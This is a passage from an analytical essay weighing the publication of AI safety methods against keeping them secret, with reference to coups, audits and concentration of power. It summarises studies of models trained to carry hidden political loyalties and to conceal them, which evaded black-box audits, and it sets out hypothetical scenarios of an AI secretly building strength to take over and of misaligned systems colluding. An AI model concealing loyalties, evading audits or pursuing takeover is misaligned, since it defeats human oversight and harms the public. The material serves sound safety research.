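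tetraspace also considers helpers who don't want a dictatorship but are afraid of human extinction. They might reason that if they refused to work for the ruler, he would hire somebody incompetent who would lose control of the AI. So they work for him, avoid every disaster and end up giving him the world. Publishing safety techniques could reduce his dependence on such people, because less able staff could follow the instructions. It would also make an accident less likely if he did hire less able staff.

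Whether this is an argument for secrecy depends partly on how someone compares permanent dictatorship with extinction. tetraspace considers withholding help with alignment to avoid the risk of dictatorship, but is uneasy about in effect deciding the fate of so many other people. tetraspace favours opposing authoritarians now, as people always have. If the world halts research on superintelligence and later resumes it, people at that time would have to decide how to handle the risk of an authoritarian taking control.

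### Checking whom a system serves

Safety research could also make it harder to seize power, because auditors can use published methods to look for hidden loyalties. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that a leading model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much less serious than helping him take over a country, but an audit should find such behaviour.

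*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models that had been given hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to reveal these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if one was right.

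The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the models. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. On the easiest group of models to audit, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly less successful on models with stronger training against disclosure, partly because false leads can distract agents. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%.

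These figures combine all 14 behaviours, so they do not show how often the agent noticed the preference for Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise in other ways. People have sometimes done better than this agent. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

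Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran a more direct test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They made three small models of different sizes that favoured one politician in certain narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. They then tried five methods of drawing out the loyalty, collecting 30 answers from each model for every combination of method and level of knowledge an auditor might have.

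When the auditor did not know whom the model served, no method succeeded in any of the 1,350 answers from the three models, even if the auditor knew the circumstances that brought out the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in three to five of the 30 answers, depending on the model. Lamerton and Roger consider this rate low, but an auditor who asked 30 such questions would have had several clues. In further models, trained on data with a smaller proportion of disloyal examples, no method succeeded more than once in 30 answers.

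An auditor looking for a planned coup could start with a short list of suspects, such as the company's chief executive and the head of state. A wider search that tested 100 possible beneficiaries in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A government buying weapons might pay for that, but a small auditing organisation probably could not.

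Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 conversations. When one in eight conversations in the data was disloyal, the monitor gave its highest rating to seven, five of which were disloyal. When the proportion was about 3%, it gave this rating to three, one of which was disloyal. The monitor missed many examples, since a sample from the first set would contain about 12 on average, but one correct warning could be enough to start an investigation. Someone more skilled might be able to design data that escapes such a check.

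The models in this experiment were small, and their loyalty often failed to appear in conversations unlike those in their training, so some of the audits may have failed because there was little behaviour to observe. Lamerton and Roger also did not test interpretability. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that researchers would at least know to look inside a model for signs that it treats one person differently from comparable people when deciding what to do. Such signs are hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge about a famous person.

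A developer could use published detection methods to practise hiding a loyalty. But the head of a leading company can already use his own company's methods, while outsiders may have none unless someone publishes them, so publication probably helps outsiders more. Outsiders would also need access to the model, because a method for checking training data is of little use to an auditor who cannot see the data. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the code behind it and records of how that code changed.

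### Systems that refuse to help

Audits matter less if a system will not assist a coup no matter who asks. A system that obeys whoever commands it gives control of the whole army to anyone who becomes commander or steals the commander's password. A system built to refuse to help with unlawful seizures of power would restore some of the protection that people lose when AI replaces soldiers.

Forethought observes that current military AI only follows instructions and leaves human operators to make sure those instructions are legal. If AI replaces the operators, it will have to judge for itself and sometimes refuse orders. The paper suggests training AI to follow the law, and also to reject requests to get round a developer's security or create hidden loyalties. Other safeguards would limit the damage if the training failed:

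- Several officials would have to approve major orders.
- The armed forces would buy AI systems from more than one developer.
- People would keep an off-switch that did not depend on the AI's own judgement.

This weakens the fifth claim, because unreliable AI cannot be relied on to defend the constitution either. Developers need good alignment techniques whether they want a system to reliably obey a president's unlawful order or reliably refuse it. Keeping those techniques secret could protect people from an obedient robot army, but it could also deprive them of one they could trust to refuse such orders.

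However, the company that builds a system decides what it will refuse. The company could keep a version without these limits for its own leaders, or retrain the model to remove them. Forethought recommends that developers avoid making unrestricted versions, or at least record their use and require permission from several people. It admits that this is difficult because staff often retrain models for legitimate research.

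Even an honest builder has to decide how the system should interpret its rules. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote them, the writers could have secret intentions. If it follows a committee's rulings, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text on its own, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible.

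A rule to obey the law also gives little protection in a country where a dictator writes the laws. The paper's proposals are mainly for democracies, and governments there may still object to limits chosen by a private company. tetraspace mentions a dispute between Anthropic and the US military over whether Anthropic could forbid the military to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI, xAI and Google had apparently accepted the military's position, so the military could turn to them instead.

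## Whether withholding safety methods spreads power or concentrates it

The US military could turn to other suppliers because several companies had built usable systems. If Anthropic alone had known how to make a reliable model, its refusal to allow mass surveillance would have been more effective, but no rival could have limited Anthropic's own power. According to the fifth claim, the difficulty of controlling AI prevents power from concentrating. But once some developers have overcome that difficulty, it may help them keep their power by stopping others from catching up.

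### Four cases

Suppose three developers have a working method for making a powerful AI system do what they want. Each developer with a usable system has a 5% chance of being malicious, independently of the others. Either ten developers can afford the necessary computing power, or only those three can.

| | Three can afford the hardware | Ten can afford the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Method withheld | 3 usable systems, 14% chance of at least one malicious holder | 3 usable systems, 14% chance |
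| Method published | 3 usable systems, 14% chance | 10 usable systems, 40% chance |

If only three developers can afford the hardware, publication does not change the number of usable systems. If ten can, publication raises the number from three to ten. Assuming each holder independently has a 5% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious then rises from about 14% (1 − 0.95³) to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

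The table assumes that, when hardware is scarce, the three developers with the method are also the three with the hardware. If only one of those three had the method, secrecy would give that developer a monopoly, and publication would raise the number of usable systems from one to three. The table also assumes that somebody already has the method. An independent researcher who discovers a method and tells nobody gives no company an advantage, but sharing it privately with a leading company would.

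Counting the usable systems also exaggerates how widely publication spreads power, because some developers have far more chips than others. Suppose there are ten developers, of which the three largest each own a quarter of the computing power and the other seven share the last quarter equally. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the shares. Here the sum is about 0.196, and dividing 1 by it gives 5.1. Publication would therefore spread power about as widely as if five equal developers had usable systems.

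### Attackers and defenders

More holders means more possible attackers, but also more people who might stop an attack. Let n be the number of holders, and d the chance that a well-meaning holder stops any given attack. If each malicious holder attacks once, the expected number of successful attacks is

n × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95d)^(n − 1)

In this formula, 0.95d is the chance that a particular other holder is well-meaning and stops the attack.

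| Chance that each well-meaning holder stops an attack | Expected successful attacks with three holders | With ten holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Ten holders of powerful AI are safer than three if each well-meaning holder has more than about a 17% chance of stopping an attack, and less safe if the chance is lower.

The chance of stopping an attack depends on the kind of attack. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but far too expensive to defend against. Ten well-meaning AI companies might be no better at stopping it than two. They could do more against hacking. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

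The formula also assumes that defences fail independently. Bostrom points out that open development makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code and algorithms, so their systems might all have the same flaw. Ten defenders who relied on one published method could then fail together.

One malicious developer among three has a much better chance of dominating the others than one among ten. With ten developers, the greater danger is probably that one of them does something destructive without needing to defeat the rest. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship therefore has more reason to favour publication than someone who mainly fears an engineered plague.

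### Spreading until somebody attacks

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2024 that humanity might solve alignment and still die. He expects the first AGI systems to follow instructions, partly because the people in charge of them like power and partly because he thinks obedience is easier to achieve than good values. The first owner could try to stop others from building AGI, perhaps by sabotaging rival projects, but the attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. If the owner failed or didn't try, more and more people would own obedient systems that could improve themselves.

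Eventually, one owner might tell a system to hide, make itself more intelligent and take over. Herd thinks whoever attacks first would probably win. He compares this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. This made him unsure whether to keep helping with alignment research.

The risk depends on time as well as the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of starting such an attack. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one attack is 18% with one owner, 45% with three and 87% with ten. Keeping the number of owners low would reduce the risk for a while, but would not make the situation permanently safe. After discussing his argument with readers, Herd similarly concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of systems under different governments, but not indefinitely unless those systems found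 a better way to cooperate.

One reader saw a contradiction in claiming both that the first attack wins and that AGI systems would spread, since the first owner should be able to stop everyone else from building them. But any such attack might kill a great many people, and a decent owner would then keep putting it off, even though a ruthless one might go ahead.

Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. Nuclear weapons also give some support to a more hopeful view, since nine states have them and deterrence has held so far. But deterrence requires knowing whom to retaliate against and being able to do so. Herd describes a hypothetical owner whose system builds strength in hidden factories, possibly underground, until it can win.

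Withholding alignment methods would slow the spread that Herd fears only if a lack of know-how were keeping the number of owners low. It also would not restrain the first owners. Herd would prefer that they halt further AGI development and share the benefits widely, which requires trusting a very small group.

### One controller or many

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the danger of central control more weight than many safety researchers do. In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%. But he feared that an organisation set up to control AI safely could also become a "Big Brother from which there is no escape".

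Buterin gave the example of Russia, where the police let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who was there, and knock on people's doors days or weeks later. A government with much better AI could go considerably further. He also observed that distrust of central power is not limited to libertarians, since governments distrust each other. People who might accept their own government as the sole controller of AI would be less happy with a major government picked at random.

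Buterin said many people had argued for an alternative he calls "polytheistic AI", in which countries, companies and individuals have separate systems so that nobody can dominate the rest. He saw its appeal but thought the balance could easily be unstable. He proposes speeding up defensive technologies and tools that help people work with AI, which might eventually let humans merge with it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he also writes that people need AI on their own machines that is explicitly loyal to them. This requires widely available methods for making an AI system serve its user. If companies kept those methods secret, individuals would have to rely on systems whose loyalty the companies controlled.

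Herd replied to the interview in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*. He had assumed that humans would not control superintelligent AI and that centralised power was fairly safe, but he now considers both assumptions highly questionable. He expects governments to take over AGI projects by telling the companies that national security requires it, and he thinks the pursuit of power tends to favour people with little conscience. A democracy that controlled AGI would have to fail only once for a dictator to gain permanent control.

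Even so, Herd thinks the "least doomed" option is to put an obedient AGI in the hands of people or institutions that are trustworthy enough. They would have to stay trustworthy only until they had worked out how to give AI good values. He expects it to be harder to build a value-aligned system correctly on the first attempt or to persuade everyone to stop, the two alternatives he considers. The interview made him think AGI was less likely to end up in trustworthy hands, but it did not change how he ranked the options.

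Buterin and Herd agree that central control is dangerous but disagree about whether there is a workable alternative. Herd expects AGI to arrive long before the technology for merging humans with it. Herd's preference for central control makes sense if a single malicious owner of AGI can defeat everyone else, but the risk of entrusting everything to one institution is harder to justify if defenders can usually resist. Neither view settles whether to publish safety methods, because a trusted institution could also use published methods, and people who want AGI to have many owners still have to worry about the worst of them.

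### Whether the runners-up could resist

Buterin worries that in a world of many AI systems, one developer might pull far ahead of the rest. If every system's capability doubles in the same time, a developer that is 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. But if more capable systems double faster, the lead grows. Suppose the leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1, and each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. The leader reaches 3 when the follower reaches 2, and 30 when the follower reaches 5.

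Buterin is more hopeful about defence in his 2025 essay, which responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between US and Chinese companies ends with a misaligned AI system killing everyone. He points out that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and asks why defenders would not have such advanced technology if attackers do. He suggests that the second-best AI system might be able to fit every building with air filters and sensors that detect pathogens.

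Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's creators, responded to the essay point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that building one dominant system and making sure it is aligned is not the only way forward. He would prefer international coordination, with a body no more dominant than the UN Security Council. But he thought a defender six months behind would probably be too far behind during very rapid progress. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader.

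Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's paper on coups, disagreed in the same discussion. He thought a defender could safely be six months behind, because building the factories and equipment for a takeover might take years. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading AI projects into one, since everyone might be protected if even one company solved alignment.

Kokotajlo also expected careful companies to lose more than three months by making their systems safe. If so, a published safety technique could help them keep up. For example, a technique that cut a company's delay from five months to two would bring it within his three-month limit. Withholding the technique would leave the defence to companies that had skipped the safety work, and their systems might not act in anyone's interests.

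Having many AI companies offers little protection if none of their systems is aligned. Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the discussion and co-wrote the coups paper, thought that several misaligned superintelligent systems would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another participant observed that companies train their systems with similar methods and data, so even hundreds of companies might produce systems with the same faults.

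### What openness does to a race

Bostrom divides the long-term dangers into a control problem, which is how to make AI do what its designers intend, and a political problem, which is how to ensure that the people it empowers use it for the common good. He expects openness about AI science and source code to produce a closer race, which makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits but makes it harder for the leader to be careful.

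If controls take six months to build and test after the rest of a system is ready, a developer with a year's lead has time to do this, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A developer with a short lead would face the same problem if the controls made its system much slower. Bostrom also expects a large group of competitors to include at least one that goes ahead without adequate safeguards.

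But he makes an exception for safety techniques, writing that sharing them "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. A technique that cut the control work from six months to one would help even a developer with a small lead.

His definition of the control problem is close to intent alignment, so his exception covers some of the methods that worry supporters of the barrier argument. He discusses at length how openness affects power, but does not examine how a published control method might make a malicious developer's unusable system usable. His exception is therefore most convincing if developers can already use their systems and the new technique mainly prevents accidents, and less convincing if some developers lack a usable system because theirs is unreliable.

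Openness can also change which groups hold power. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and this favours rich companies and existing governments. If a few missing ideas are the main obstacle, openness favours small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which researchers discover ideas at random. If a project needs k ideas, its chance of success is

(1 − e^(−rny))^k

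where n is the number of researchers, y is the number of years, and r is the rate at which each one finds any particular idea. Suppose one researcher working alone has about a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea in the time available, while a team of ten has about a 63% chance. If the project needs five secret ideas, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of them are public, it is only about 6.6 times as likely.

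This supports the fear that publication could help a small malicious group, but only if the group has enough hardware to use the ideas. It also shows that secrecy can favour organisations that are already large. Publishing four of the ideas makes both projects more likely to succeed and removes almost all of the larger team's relative advantage.

A government might also find it easier to take control of a secret project than one whose methods were public, because the secret project would have more proprietary material to seize. But Bostrom thinks openness about what AI can do would make nationalisation easier, since officials would know when to intervene. Publishing a method and publishing the results of a capability test could therefore have opposite effects on a government's power.

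Bostrom tentatively concludes that the political effects of openness, on balance, make an existential catastrophe more likely, because many independent powers may fail to coordinate. He admits that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to accept a closer race, since it makes a wide distribution of benefits more likely. His conclusion is about openness in AI generally, so his exception for safety techniques still applies.

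### Sharing a model without sharing control

Releasing a finished model spreads more power than publishing a safety technique, because the recipient gets a working system. But even a release may do little to spread control over the most advanced AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that people might want to share more widely: developing AI, using it, profiting from it and governing it.

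They think open release helps most with development, because people can study a model and adapt it to their own needs. Users can also run it without the original company's permission, and competition from adapted versions may reduce the large companies' profits. But few outsiders have the money, data and staff to train the next leading model, and open release gives the public little say in what companies or governments do.

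Releasing a model openly can strengthen the company that releases it. Outside programmers improve the model and build products around it. The company can then use their improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Linux, the free operating system, allowed many organisations to compete with Microsoft and Apple. Seger and colleagues warn against expecting the same from open AI models, because programmers could work on Linux without buying the hardware needed to train a large model.

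Their reasoning also implies that publishing safety techniques can do only a limited amount to reduce concentration of power. If access to a complete model does not bring someone to the frontier, a paper on how to make models obedient will rarely do so. Small developers would mainly gain more control over models that other people had trained. This could still matter politically. For example, a newspaper could adapt an open-weight model to serve its readers rather than rely on a company's chatbot with hidden instructions.

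Seger and colleagues suggest ways to spread control over AI without spreading dangerous systems. Citizens' assemblies could advise on important decisions, and the public could help choose companies' boards. Governments could require permission to release very capable models. If a model could discover both medicines and new poisons, a few authorised people could operate it while everyone shared the medicines. These proposals weaken the case for publication as a remedy for monopoly if the institutions can overrule the companies in practice.

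### Who is at the frontier

The number of developers at the frontier depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. A participant in the discussion Kokotajlo started put the number of top AI companies at three to five in 2025. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the leading models, by Epoch AI's main measure. Their developers would narrowly miss Kokotajlo's three-month limit but fall within Davidson's six-month limit.

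If AI begins to speed up its own development, a four-month lead would represent much more progress, so months may become a poor measure of the gap. But several developers are this close together, which suggests that no company had a secret safety method that put it far ahead.

Hardware is the main obstacle to training a leading model, and it accounts for more of the remaining gap between leading companies and others than safety know-how does. Preference training and training on written principles have been public since at least 2022, and companies outside the leading group already release models that follow instructions well enough for other people to use.

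Revenue from customers may also protect the leading companies, because they can spend it on their next models while newcomers have to raise money elsewhere. But this protection seems to be weakening too, now that open-weight models can do much of the programming work that customers pay for. Customers who can switch to these models depend less on the leading companies, even if no newcomer ever overtakes them.

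For current methods, 2026 is therefore closest to the case in the table where developers have published the method but few can afford the hardware. Withholding another small improvement to preference training would probably change little, but withholding a new method for controlling much more capable systems could have a larger effect. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that at least one developer with plenty of hardware lacked such a method.

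If one rival solved that problem and kept the solution secret, it might be the only company able to sell systems at that level. Publishing the solution would benefit OpenAI and any other company with a comparable model long before it helped a small group without one. At first, publication would turn a possible monopoly into competition among a few large companies. Smaller developers, including dangerous actors, could use the method later, when the necessary computing power became cheap enough.

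## Choices between full publication and secrecy

A company that found a way to control much more capable AI systems could publish the method but withhold its code and data, delay publication, share the method with a few other developers, or show it only to auditors. A company that keeps a method secret can still release it later, but it cannot take back a paper that people have already downloaded.

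| Choice | Barrier it preserves | How long the barrier may last | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Only hardware, access to a strong model and basic skill | Until these become cheaper or easier to get | Dangerous actors get a working tool at once |
| Publish the method but not the data, code or weights | The work of rebuilding the technique | Months for a skilled team, perhaps less with AI agents | Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments exactly, and small careful developers may be unable to rebuild the technique |
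| Delay | Know-how | Until the release, or until someone else finds the method | Research elsewhere slows, and other developers' systems stay less safe in the meantime |
| Share within a trusted group | Know-how, for everyone outside the group | Until a member leaks it or an outsider finds it | Fewer people look for faults, and careful outsiders fall behind |
| Give access to auditors only | Know-how, for almost everyone | Until an auditor leaks it or an outsider finds it | Auditors may find faults, but no other developer's systems become safer |
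| Keep it secret | Know-how | Longest for an original idea, shortest for a small variation on a public one | Slower research, no outside scrutiny and no safer systems elsewhere |

These are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have measured how long such barriers last for safety techniques. The best evidence comes from organisations that tried one of these choices, mostly with other kinds of research.

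### GPT-2 and the value of a delay

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it was withholding the larger versions of GPT-2. It also withheld the training code and the full dataset, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out. OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the project, explains that the time between releases allowed it to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

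Before releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI had four research organisations study it. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest scored 6.72. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* mentions this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could customise GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

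The delay in releasing GPT-2 did not hold skilled teams back for long. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. In November, OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, but GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI admitted it could not know about every threat.

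The delay also made OpenAI's claims harder to check. EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them, though it took no position on whether withholding the model was right.

OpenAI published its main safety tool, a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, although it knew that people could use the detector to learn how to evade it. It wanted to help other researchers study detection, which it did not think was accurate enough to use alone.

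### Closed research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further than delaying publication. In its *2018 Update*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody specifically decided to release them. MIRI was looking for basic ideas about how to build AI that people could align, and Soares thought it would be hard to predict what else those ideas might lead to.

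Soares compared safety ideas to two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest error a calculation could contain. It makes the result more trustworthy but does not make the calculation faster, so a safety idea like this would be harmless to share. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A safety idea like that might greatly advance AI years later, so Soares thought its publication might need to be delayed for a very long time.

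He also reported that MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas they feared might be dangerous. They said they could think more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long approval process.

Soares expected MIRI's nondisclosure policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit people, attract donors, get scientific feedback and work with outsiders. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy would be useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about its effects (Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018)).

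It generated very little. Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could not judge, because they had not seen the work. If MIRI had published it, they might have found a fatal flaw sooner, but they might also have ignored the work. MIRI also thought little of most of the proposals that other researchers did publish.

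MIRI later put policy and public communication ahead of research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time and more hopeful that governments would listen. MIRI now depended much more on telling people what it thought, although the change was not a judgment on secrecy.

### Secrecy for commercial reasons

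Companies also restrict publication to protect their business. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)).

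A six-month embargo delays a hostile developer by at most six months. Withholding research on models' faults is more troubling for safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told a newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Tests that reveal a model's faults are among the most useful things a laboratory can give outsiders, but a company has a commercial reason to hide them. A publication committee set up to stop misuse could start hiding them too, since nobody outside would see what it had rejected.

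It is hard to tell whether the restrictions helped Google, because many other things affected how its models compared with rivals. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models had fallen behind the leading American ones, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

### Whether safety researchers should stop publishing

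Some people in AI safety think researchers should publish almost nothing about AI and share their ideas only with colleagues they trust. They argue that hardly any finding helps alignment without also helping capability, and that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe. On this view, a researcher should ask whether a paper helps alignment more than it helps capability, and the answer will usually be no. They don't think a new paper is justified just because its idea is already public, since the paper brings the idea to more people's attention.

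One common argument for publishing is that most research has little effect on capability. Good ideas for improving AI are hard to find, and experienced developers ignore most new ones until someone shows they work. A rough calculation also favours publishing. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, and all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, that work would grow by only 10%. If they instead stopped publishing, and this halved their progress, the proportional loss to safety research would be five times as large.

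The calculation could be badly wrong if a few safety papers increase capability enormously, as some people believe the early papers on preference training did. It also leaves out the barrier argument, which can apply even to a paper that adds nothing to capability.

Another reply is that secrecy isolates researchers. People who are afraid of saying something dangerous may also become afraid to think about it, and they lose colleagues who would have told them when an idea was wrong. MIRI's experience with private research suggests the opposite, but its researchers could still talk to each other, unlike a student working alone. Supporters of secrecy admit that there is no good system for sharing research privately, and one of them advises people to keep their ideas to themselves.

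Advice to be cautious about publishing may hurt newcomers the most. Their first projects very rarely matter enough to do harm, yet some newcomers become so anxious about publishing that they might leave the field. Asking a more experienced researcher to look at a draft is sensible when a result is unusually promising, but requiring this for every blog post would probably discourage many people from writing.

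A safety method cannot protect anyone if the people building AI have never heard of it. The obscurity that some researchers find reassuring is also poor protection against the most capable readers. Someone trying to invent a new kind of AI may already know which piece they are missing and search for an obscure paper that supplies it, while an ordinary company that could have used the paper to make its chatbot safer never comes across it.

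A research group whose members trust each other can avoid some of these problems. They can discuss an idea freely among themselves, then show it to a few outsiders, and decide whether to publish it more widely once they understand it better. This works best for large organisations, which can find critics among their own staff.

### What leading developers do now

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as quoted by Axios. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Anthropic similarly said in its 2023 statement of core views on AI safety that it generally did not publish research meant to make AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

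Both companies therefore assume that safety research is good to share, which the barrier argument disputes. They mostly act in line with what they say. OpenAI published its work on the internal features behind emergent misalignment, and in August 2026 Anthropic released software for running AI agents that look for alignment methods. Both keep the weights of their leading models private.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek shares more of its finished systems. In January 2025 it released the weights of its R1 model with a paper on how it trained the model. A longer version, published in *Nature* that September, included safety tests. DeepSeek did not release the training data. For someone who wants an obedient model, weights like these are much more useful than another paper on alignment.

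### Asking authors to discuss misuse

A developer that publishes a method can at least warn readers how someone might misuse it. Ball and Hackemann want alignment researchers to do this sincerely in their papers. Many leading AI conferences already ask for a statement about a paper's effects on society. But when Ashurst and colleagues studied the statements from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, they found that most authors engaged superficially and emphasised benefits over harms.

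In interviews by Do and colleagues, computer scientists agreed that they should think about unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because academic culture rewards rapid progress. Conferences can also make it easy to avoid thinking about them. ICML, a leading AI conference, tells authors that a standard sentence will often be enough if the ethical issues are already well known. Ball and Hackemann object that this discourages serious thought.

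A more useful statement could name the kind of actor that might misuse the method, what that actor still lacks, and how much of that the paper supplies. For a cheaper form of preference training, the authors might write that a government with its own model could use the method to enforce an ideology but would still have to collect the comparisons to train on. Reviewers could then ask whether the authors should withhold the code or the data.

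Authors usually write statements about possible misuse when they have finished the work and want to publish it, so they have little reason to find a serious problem. A very detailed statement might also give a malicious reader ideas. But for most safety papers the misuses are fairly obvious, and a frank paragraph about them would reveal very little.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Recent laws require large AI developers to describe their safety measures, but not to explain how to reproduce them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers can leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. New York's RAISE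 Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose more technical detail, but much of it goes only to officials. Ball and Hackemann note that developers must already disclose their training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this disclosure to independent auditors. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

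A company's account of its safety practices might state that it removes dangerous biology from its training data, tests the finished model and delays release if the model fails. For others to use the method, the company would also have to explain how to build the filter, what examples to train it on and where to set the threshold. Without those details, the account still lets outsiders notice when the company breaks its promises. It gives a dangerous actor almost nothing to build with, but also very little to a careful competitor. Laws that require only such an account therefore leave the decision about publishing a technique almost entirely to the developer.

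### Deciding what to do with a biology filter

Suppose a laboratory has built a better filter for removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Models trained on the filtered data know much less about such weapons and almost as much about ordinary biology. The laboratory now has the trained filter, the examples that specialists labelled for it, a collection of everything it removed, and a paper describing the method.

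The collection of removed pages becomes more dangerous as the filter improves. If 10,000 of a billion pages are hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of them but also removes one harmless page in 1,000 would produce a collection of about a million pages, less than 1% of them hazardous. If it removed only one harmless page in 100,000, the collection would contain about 19,500 pages, nearly half of them hazardous. The second filter is much better for the model because it removes less harmless biology, but it leaves a malicious reader with far less sorting to do.

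**Publishing everything** would let every developer use the filter immediately. It would also irreversibly release the sorted collection and a tool that can find hazardous text as easily as remove it.

**Publishing only the paper** would leave other developers to find and label the text themselves. A competent developer could hire specialists and build its own filter, though a small one might not be able to afford them. The paper itself offers little to someone who wants a weapon, because the method makes models less useful to him. A censor could adapt the method, but censors already have filters. The paper would have to describe the hazardous subjects in general terms, since a precise list could also be dangerous.

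If five developers each release one open-weight model a year, delaying the paper by six months means that two or three more models come out without the filter, and nobody can recall them. A delay of a few weeks is easier to justify because it gives biosecurity specialists time to check the draft for details that the authors should remove.

**Sharing the trained filter with a trusted group** would spare other developers most of the work, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of members. If each of five holders has a 2% chance per year of losing the filter to a thief or a careless employee, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the first year and 40% over five years. The group could also exclude the developers with the most reason to use the filter. These are the ones that release open weights, since they cannot block a question once someone else is running the model, and several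 of the leading ones are Chinese.

**Giving auditors access** would help show whether the filter works and whether it also removes things it shouldn't, such as research on vaccines. The auditors could do this with the trained filter and their own test pages, without receiving the collection. Giving them access would not by itself make anyone else's models safer.

Keeping the filter secret would protect people only from the laboratory's own models, and someone who wanted help with a weapon would use a different model.

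The laboratory should probably publish the paper after a short specialist review, and share the trained filter and the labelled examples with developers that can keep them secure, including makers of open-weight models. It should let auditors test the filter and publish their findings. It has no good reason to share the collection, and could delete it after checking the filter's mistakes to prevent theft.
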